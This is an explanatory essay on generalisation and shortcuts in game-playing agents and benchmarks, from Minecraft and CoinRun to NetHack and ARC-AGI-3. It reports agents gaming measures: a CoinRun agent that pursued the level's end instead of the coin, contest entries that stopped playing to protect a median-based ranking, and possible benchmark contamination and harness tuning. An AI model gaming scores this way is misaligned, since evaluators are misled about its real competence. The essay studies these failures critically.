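Later agents have obtained diamonds without a behaviour tree. For *Video PreTraining* (VPT), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) recorded about 2,000 hours of play, including every key press and mouse movement. They trained a network on these recordings to infer the player's actions from the video, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. A second network learned to imitate the labelled videos and then practised in the game for rewards. It made a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes.

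*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learns without human recordings. It learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on its own predictions. All the DreamerV3 agents trained in Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 12 times the MineRL limit, in a version of the game where blocks break faster than normal.

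Its successor, Dreamer 4, returned to recorded play and learned from it alone, without practising in the real game (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It found diamonds in fewer than 1% of test episodes.

These agents played in randomly generated worlds, so they couldn't have obtained diamonds just by replaying a stored route. Their success rates aren't directly comparable, because the controls, time limits and rules for breaking blocks differed.

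### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to learn from recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict what a person did in each situation. Labonne's tree-chopper works like this:

1. Take the images from human recordings, together with the action the person chose at each one.
2. Reduce the possible actions to seven, such as attacking, moving forward and turning left, and drop any moment that fits none of them.
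3. Train the network to predict the action from the image.
4. In a new world, show the network each image as it appears and draw an action from the probabilities it gives.

The clone sends the action people usually took when the screen looked similar, so unlike a replay, it can walk to a tree that is in none of the recordings. Cloning is also fast. The contest's organisers, cited by Labonne, claim that imitation took 15 minutes to reach a level of tree-chopping that took reinforcement learning eight hours.

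But the recordings mostly show situations that competent players get into. After a mistake, the clone may end up in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much this can hurt performance.

Suppose an episode has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert at step t, measured in the situations that the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all steps. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the argument goes as follows:

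1. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert could reach. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. The recordings tell us nothing about how the clone behaves after that. In the worst case, it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and every later step, which adds up to T − t + 1.
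3. The expected extra cost is at most the sum of εₜ(T − t + 1) over all steps. Since T − t + 1 is never more than T, this sum is at most T times the sum of εₜ. The sum of εₜ is Tε, so the total is at most T²ε.

In symbols, with C for the expected cost of an episode:

C(clone) ≤ C(expert) + T²ε

The total loss can grow with the square of the episode's length because a longer episode has more chances for a mistake and more steps afterwards that it can affect. Suppose a clone crossing a narrow bridge has a 0.1% chance of stepping off at each step. If it loses 1 point for every step from the fall onwards, it loses 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. The bound is 10 points for 100 steps and 40 for 200. If the clone could climb straight back after each fall, its average loss would be only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

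Tree-chopping is usually closer to the second case, because a player who walks past a tree can turn back. Digging into lava is closer to the first.

The error rate in the bound also has to be measured in the worlds used in the test. A clone may match the expert 99.9% of the time in its training worlds and much less often in new ones, in which case its training error rate is a poor guide to its test score. Testers can estimate the error rate in new worlds by recording an expert in held-out worlds and counting how often the clone would have acted differently.

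One remedy is to collect expert advice on the situations that the clone's mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger, in which the clone plays, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the clone trains again with these answers added. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss, the clone's shortfall against the expert grows in proportion to T instead of T². The method needs an expert who can answer questions during training, so a fixed set of recordings isn't enough.

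### Imitation followed by practice in Obstacle Tower

An agent can also learn to recover from its mistakes by practising. Alex Nichol, who won the Obstacle Tower Challenge, first trained a network to imitate recordings of human play and then let it practise with PPO. During practice, he penalised the agent for straying too far from the actions the original imitation network would have chosen. This made it explore roughly as a person would, instead of pressing buttons at random.

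PyTorchRL's later agent used no human demonstrations and climbed about four floors higher on average in the contest's towers. It needed a great deal of practice, and Kanervisto and colleagues cite the work behind PyTorchRL as an example of success through massive computing power.

So demonstrations weren't essential for a high score. They probably reduced the practice needed, because random play rarely gets through a locked door, but these two results can't show by how much, because the agents differed in design, training time and test conditions.

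### Go-Explore: from one lucky run to a policy

Go-Explore makes its own demonstrations. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed it for Atari games in which rewards are so rare that ordinary learning agents hardly ever find one. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a skull just to get the first key. *Go-Explore* describes two phases. The first searches a deterministic version of the game:

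1. Shrink each screen to a tiny grey image, and treat all screens that give the same image as one place.
2. For each place reached so far, save the state of the game and the actions that led there.
3. Pick a saved place, restore its state and take random actions from there.
4. Save any new places, and replace an old route if the new one is shorter or scores more.

Unlike the Brute, Go-Explore returns directly to a promising place and merges routes that reach similar screens, so it can search much further.

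The first phase produces a recording that works only without noise. The second phase uses it to train a policy. The agent starts near the end of the recording, in a game with sticky actions, and practises until it scores at least as well as the recording did from that point. The starting point then moves a little earlier each time the agent succeeds, until it can play from the beginning. At each stage it has to learn only a short new stretch, because it already knows how to continue from there.

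The policies averaged over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. When the search could also use hand-coded information, such as the player's position and the room number, the average rose to over 650,000. In Pitfall, where earlier learning agents had never scored above zero, the version that used this information averaged almost 60,000.

These results led to a dispute about determinism. When the researchers announced their first scores in 2018, they had tested the policies with random no-ops, a weaker test than sticky actions. Critics objected that the scores weren't comparable with those of agents that had faced sticky actions throughout training. They also pointed out that a robot can't restore a saved state of the real world.

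The researchers replied that noise should be required in the test but not in training, since developers often train robots in simulators that they can reset. The 2019 paper then reported tests with sticky actions, which answered the objection about the test. What training should allow depends on the benchmark's purpose. If the benchmark measures how well an agent learns in a world that nobody can reset, restoring states gives Go-Explore an unfair advantage.

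In a later paper, *First return, then explore* (2021), the same researchers added a version that never restores a state. It trains a policy to return to a chosen place and then explores from there. This version can learn with sticky actions from the start because the policy can correct its course on the way.

Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every episode, so neither version had to cope with a new layout, and the policies could still have memorised where the keys are. To prepare a policy for new seeds, a developer would have to search many training worlds and train the policy on recordings from all of them.

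### Moving a recorded movement along with the object

In robotics, a recorded movement often fails only because an object has moved. Picking up a mug by its handle takes much the same hand movement relative to the mug, wherever the mug is. A robot can therefore line itself up with the object and then replay the recording.

Di Palo and Johns (2023) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*. Their method has three stages:

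1. Compare the camera's view of the object with stored demonstrations and pick the most similar one.
2. Move the hand until the object looks as it did at the start of that demonstration.
3. Replay the recorded movement from there.

The first two stages respond to what the camera sees, and only the last is open-loop. In tests on real tasks such as grasping, pouring and inserting, this approach needed far fewer demonstrations than a network trained to do everything at once. Johns and other colleagues later used a related method in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) to teach a robot 1,000 everyday tasks with less than 24 hours of human demonstration.

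If the software knows exactly where the object is, it can calculate the new movement directly. Let O be the object's position and orientation in the recording, O′ its new position and orientation, and Hₜ the recorded position and orientation of the hand at step t. The new movement is:

H′ₜ = O′ O⁻¹ Hₜ

O⁻¹Hₜ is the hand's pose relative to the object, and multiplying O′ by it gives the hand's pose in the new scene. Suppose the mug was 40 cm to the right and 20 cm forward, and the hand was 10 cm beyond it, at (40, 30). If the mug is now at (55, 25) and has been turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the hand should go 10 cm to the left of it, to (45, 25). A plain replay would send the hand to (40, 30) again and miss the mug.

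Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) use this calculation in *MimicGen* to produce training data. They divide each human recording into segments that each involve one object, such as grasping a mug or putting it in a drawer. In a simulated scene with a new layout, the software adjusts each segment to its object's new position, joins the segments with simple connecting movements and runs the result. It keeps the new recording only if the task succeeds. MimicGen produced more than 50,000 recordings across 18 tasks from about 200 human ones, and the researchers used them to train policies by imitation.

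The calculation helps when an object has moved, as in the soup example, where the robot failed because someone had moved the basket five centimetres. It doesn't help if the new object has a different shape, something blocks the path or the task needs a different sequence of steps. A robot replaying the final segment also can't react if the object slips. Because MimicGen discards failed attempts, its training data may contain few of the hardest layouts.

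### Stored procedures in language-model agents

Language-model agents can store what worked as text or code and look it up later. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this in Minecraft:

1. A language model proposes a task, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and writes a short program for it.
2. The program runs in the game, and the model corrects it using the error messages and the results.
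3. If the task succeeds, the agent stores the program with a description of what it does.
4. For a new task, the agent retrieves the five programs with the most similar descriptions, and the model can reuse or combine them.

A stored program is more flexible than a list of key presses because it can contain an instruction such as "find the nearest log and walk to it", which produces different steps in different worlds. Voyager got the positions of nearby blocks directly from the game, so it didn't have to work them out from images, which had been the hardest part for scripts in the MineRL contest. In a new world, starting with an empty inventory, the agent completed all four unfamiliar tasks it was given, and the stored programs reduced the number of attempts it needed.

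A library of procedures is useful only if the agent finds the right one. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) tests this step separately, using household tasks described in text. The agent has to find stored examples that use the same procedure as a new task, even if the objects differ. For example, a recording of heating an egg and putting it on a table could help with heating a potato and putting it on a shelf.

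Retrieval precision, the share of search results that are relevant, fell from 84% in familiar contexts to 59% in new ones. If a task needs three procedures in a row and these figures are the chances of finding each one, the chance of finding all three falls from 59% to 21%, even if every stored procedure would have worked. Searches that compared the wording of tasks worked worst with unfamiliar objects, while general summaries of each procedure, written by a language model, transferred more reliably.

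## Which shortcuts survive a change of seed?

A new seed changes only what the generator varies, so an agent can still exploit anything that stays the same in every world. That may be a feature of the levels, a rule of the game or the general type of task. Held-out seeds can't expose such a shortcut, because it works as well in the test worlds as in the training ones.

### The coin that never moved

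In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. An agent can learn to get the coin or just to run right while avoiding obstacles, and either strategy earns a full score on every seed. The best agents scored 98% on held-out levels, which they could have done with either strategy.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by moving the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

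This is *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in the new worlds but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the end. The agent's policy π then satisfies:

in the training worlds: π ≈ best policy for R′ ≈ best policy for R
in the test worlds: π ≈ best policy for R′, but not for R

Langosco and colleagues show their success rates only in a chart. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels and gave exact figures. They also ran a simple program that randomly chooses to move right, jump right, or move down and right.

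| Player | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, without human help | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The trained agent's 59% is only 3.6 points above the result in the first row, so it may not reflect even partial success at finding coins. With this many levels, the lead is too large to be luck, but Armstrong and colleagues think it may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind the agent.

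ACE is a proprietary method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, so outsiders can't easily check it. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two guesses about what the reward was for. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent then trained in the new levels. ACE could therefore adapt to the change only after encountering it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a simpler check by making the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had probably been picking up coins only by bumping into them. Their agent had almost 100 million training levels available, 1,000 times as many as Langosco's, but the extra seeds didn't help because the coin was at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues found a slightly weaker effect. Their agent missed the coin less often than one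 that couldn't see it would have, so it may not have ignored coins completely.

"Run to the end" could mean going right or going to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned to rely on different constants.

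The remedy is to vary the constant feature during training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins elsewhere in the level too.

A little variation doesn't always remove a shortcut, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a larger region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

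The feature that stays constant across seeds can also be a proportion. In another of their games, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

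### Programs written for one game

NetHack's monsters, items and rules are the same in every dungeon, so a programmer can write a program based on them once and use it on every seed. The NetHack Challenge of 2021 compared such programs with agents that learned to play.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which entrants could train a network, write a program by hand or combine the two. The game rotated the character's role, so a program written only for strong fighters would do badly. The organisers ran each final submission for 4,096 games and ranked the agents by number of games won, then by median score.

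Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. Even that entry, RAPH, was a hybrid. It had learned how to fight, but hand-written rules decided when to fight and handled exploring and eating. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) gives hand-written programs a lead of more than four times, probably because it compares them with more purely neural agents.

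AutoAscend isn't a recording. It keeps a map of the dungeon, including levels it has left, and chooses between strategies according to what is happening:

1. It explores the level until it notices a monster.
2. It then switches to combat, gives each of 34 possible actions a score and takes the best one.
3. If its health gets too low, emergency healing interrupts the fight.
4. It eats safe, fresh corpses when it can and carried rations when it is hungry. It prays only as a last resort, at least 500 turns after its last prayer.

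No agent came close to winning the game. Winning requires getting through about 50 dungeon levels, and winning human games average 6.98 million points, about 1,300 times AutoAscend's median. AutoAscend did much better with strong characters, and one in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000 points.

Some entrants also exploited the ranking rule, which stayed the same on every seed. An agent can't raise its median by improving a score that is already above it, so some agents stopped playing once they had enough points. Others kept weak characters on the first few levels, where they were safer but made no progress towards winning.

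BotHack was the first program to win NetHack. According to *LuckyMera* (2023), a paper on another framework for NetHack agents, it won mostly through an exploit that no longer works in the current version. An exploit in the game's rules can keep working on any number of new seeds until a software update removes it.

### NetHack in 2026

Language-model agents now write some of these programs themselves. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) gave each model ten new dungeons per round for 41 rounds. The model's network never changed, but after each round the model studied its games and revised notes and Python tools that it could use in the next round. The table gives approximate average scores.

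| Model | First three rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 680 | 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 700 | 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 570 | 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 210 | 120 |

Only Opus 5.5 improved clearly. In an early game, it died while trying to pray by sending raw key presses. It added a rule to pray only through a controller it had written, and in a later game the prayer healed it. Because every round used new dungeons, the improvement can't have come from stored routes.

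Opus 5.5's average score of 6,000 isn't comparable with AutoAscend's 5,300. Singh and colleagues used only a Valkyrie, one of the easiest roles, and report averages, which a few lucky games can raise. One game scored 25,822, which added nearly 2,600 to the average of its ten-game round. A fair comparison would use the median over all roles. An average of 6,000 is also only about half of 12,200, the lowest possible winning score.

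Scores also depend heavily on the actions available to the model. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), GPT-5 played the same game 32 times with each of two sets of actions, without any practice. It averaged 1,279 points when it could use skills written as code, and 233 when it had to choose basic actions one at a time. Part of the higher score is therefore due to the code.

### Shortcut or narrow competence?

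Whether AutoAscend takes a shortcut depends on what the test is for. AutoAscend can, up to a point, handle a dungeon it hasn't met before, because it reads the screen, recovers from setbacks and doesn't depend on any particular map. If the test is meant to measure that ability, AutoAscend's score is fair evidence of competence on new seeds from the same generator.

The same score is misleading if the test is meant to measure how well an agent learns. AutoAscend's programmers did the learning and wrote their conclusions into the program. The MineRL organisers banned hand-written behaviour from their research track for much the same reason. Changing the seed won't distinguish learned behaviour from hand-written behaviour, because the 500-turn rule for prayers is as useful in a new dungeon as in an old one.

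Changing the rules would test competence outside the original generator. Suppose a modified NetHack required 2,000 turns between prayers and made poisonous some corpses that are normally safe. A player who learns from experience could discover these changes and adapt. AutoAscend would probably fail the test, because it would keep praying too early until someone edited its code.

Opus 5.5 is harder to classify. It wrote its own tools from experience, which is a kind of learning, but it may also have known a great deal about NetHack from text. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the benefit of experience from the benefit of the extra computing used to analyse it. To do so, they suggest letting a model use the same amount of computing to revise its tools without feedback from its games.

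### Practising on millions of similar tasks

An agent can also practise on so many generated tasks that every test task resembles one it has already solved. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that this has happened with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The official test puzzles are hidden, and each is supposed to differ from the others.

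The Foundation describes how a developer could get round this:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same type.
2. Have the model solve them, and use a program to check the answers.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat, if necessary for millions of puzzles.

A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose each puzzle applies three rules in order, each from a list of 50, which gives 50³ = 125,000 possible puzzles. A model practises on N random ones. If k of the possible puzzles are close enough to a given test puzzle to be useful, the chance of having practised on at least one of them is:

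coverage ≈ 1 − e^(−kN / 125,000)

If only the identical puzzle helps, k is 1. If the model can work out one unfamiliar step by itself, any puzzle with at least two of the three rules in the right places helps, and k is 1 + 3 × 49 = 148.

| Practice puzzles | Identical puzzle needed | Two matching rules are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 7.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.97% | over 99.9% |

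A model that can adapt a little therefore needs far less practice than one that can only look up answers. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't help, just as it didn't with the biased junctions, where a few common worlds made up most of any new sample. Puzzles based on rules outside the list would still be unfamiliar, however long the model had practised.

The Foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or the colour each number stands for. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the benchmark's own colour code. Even someone who knew the ten colours would have only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly, so the model was almost certainly trained on ARC-AGI material.

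That doesn't show dense coverage. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model could learn the colours from them, or from articles and code about them, without practising on any generated puzzles. Knowing the colours also doesn't show that the model had seen anything close to the hidden puzzles, or that familiarity raised its score. The Foundation calls the example "one bit of evidence" and says that the coverage may have been incidental. Its claim about the scores is plausible, but this example supports it only weakly.

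There is better evidence that developers practise on generated puzzles. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, used synthetic data and further training during the test. It scored 24%, so synthetic practice at that scale, with a small model, was far from enough to reach the 85% needed for the grand prize.

One could test for the effect by shuffling the numbers, so that 3 stands for what used to be 6, and seeing whether scores fall. The logic of most puzzles would stay the same, so a large fall would show that a model relies on the familiar code. If scores didn't fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because the developer could have shuffled the numbers in training too.

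Nobody objects when a CoinRun agent trains on two million levels and then does well on new ones, because CoinRun is meant to test whether an agent has learned the game. The Foundation wants to measure how well a system adapts to a task it hasn't practised. For that purpose, dense practice is a shortcut, even if the resulting skill is real.

### A harness that worked on some games

In ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of puzzles, the concern is often that the harness may contain advice or tools that suit the games its designers know.

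Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three public games. A game frame has 4,096 cells, so a model that keeps every frame in its context window soon runs out of room. The harness let the model write Python code to search its past moves and pick out what mattered. With it, the model finished all three games in about as many moves as people take.

The Foundation then tried the harness on the other public games, which the researchers couldn't access when they built it. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's scores on two of them.

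| Game | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| TR87 (a variant) | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the right support, the same model got a nearly perfect score on TR87, so it could read the frames and send valid moves. That support wasn't enough on BP35.

The Foundation goes further and concludes that success with such harnesses on seen games "does not translate to unseen environments". Its example doesn't quite fit, because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the Duke team had used either. The harness transferred to one unfamiliar game and failed on another, so "unreliable" would be a fairer summary, though two games are too few to show how often it transfers.

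When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the Foundation decided to give every model the same short prompt and no special harness on its official leaderboard. Anyone who uses a harness can publish self-reported scores on a separate community leaderboard.

### Testing outside the public distribution

As a broader remedy, the Foundation deliberately makes the hidden tasks different from the public ones. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 share few rules with the public games, so practising on millions of imitations of the public games should help much less. Someone would have to imitate a far broader class of games without knowing what the hidden ones contain.

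This makes failures harder to interpret, because the test may now measure a different skill. Suppose an agent wins in 95% of new toy grids with one wall, and in 40% of grids with two walls and a locked door. The agent may have relied on there being only one wall, it may navigate well but know nothing about locks, or the new grids may be harder. The ARC-AGI-3 private games are both unfamiliar and significantly more difficult, so a lower score on them can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

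The moved coin raises a version of the same problem. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end were the same thing, so the agent had no way to learn which one mattered. The test still revealed a failure that the agent's designers would care about, because they wanted it to get the coin, though a critic could say that the test relied on a distinction that the training never made.

People can finish the ARC-AGI-3 games without special training, which answers part of the objection. The designers also tried to use only basic ideas such as objects, geometry and simple physics, and to avoid words and cultural symbols. Still, people have a lifetime of experience with objects, and a game that is fair to them may depend on something a model has had little chance to learn.

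Changing one thing at a time makes results easier to interpret. Moving the coin was informative because the enemies, obstacles and controls stayed the same. Testers could apply this to hidden games by including some with familiar rules at the new level of difficulty, and others with new rules at the old level. If an agent fails only on the second group, difficulty isn't the explanation.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

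Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly after the benchmark's release in March 2026, when the best model had 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores, which the Foundation published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

- 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models
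- 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in its working text.

The Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Neither score can come from replaying the public recordings, because those recordings are of different games.

The scoring formula may exaggerate the gap. An agent that finished every level but needed 26% more moves than the human baseline would score (1/1.26)², or about 63%. An agent that matched the baseline in 63% of the games and failed completely in the rest would get the same score, even though it understood fewer games. We can't tell from the average alone which agent Astra resembles more. A score of 99.9% is much less ambiguous, because it requires finishing nearly every level at close to the human pace or better.

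OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The Next Web disagreed in the headline of its report, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), and pointed out that the two scores come from the same day, so they don't show progress over time. The Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of such claims, disputes that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

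Much of this depends on whether the adapter is part of the model or special preparation for the test. A tool for managing long records is useful in many jobs besides games, so Astra's developers could reasonably count it as part of their system. The Foundation itself predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning. But a company that designs its own adapter may tune it to a known test, as the Duke team did with three games. Running the same adapter, unchanged, on other long tasks would help show which it is.

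Neither score rules out dense practice. OpenAI could have trained Astra, deliberately or not, on many generated games, some of which resembled the hidden ones. The semi-private games may also have leaked, and the fully private ones can't easily replace them, because sending those to OpenAI would risk leaking them too.
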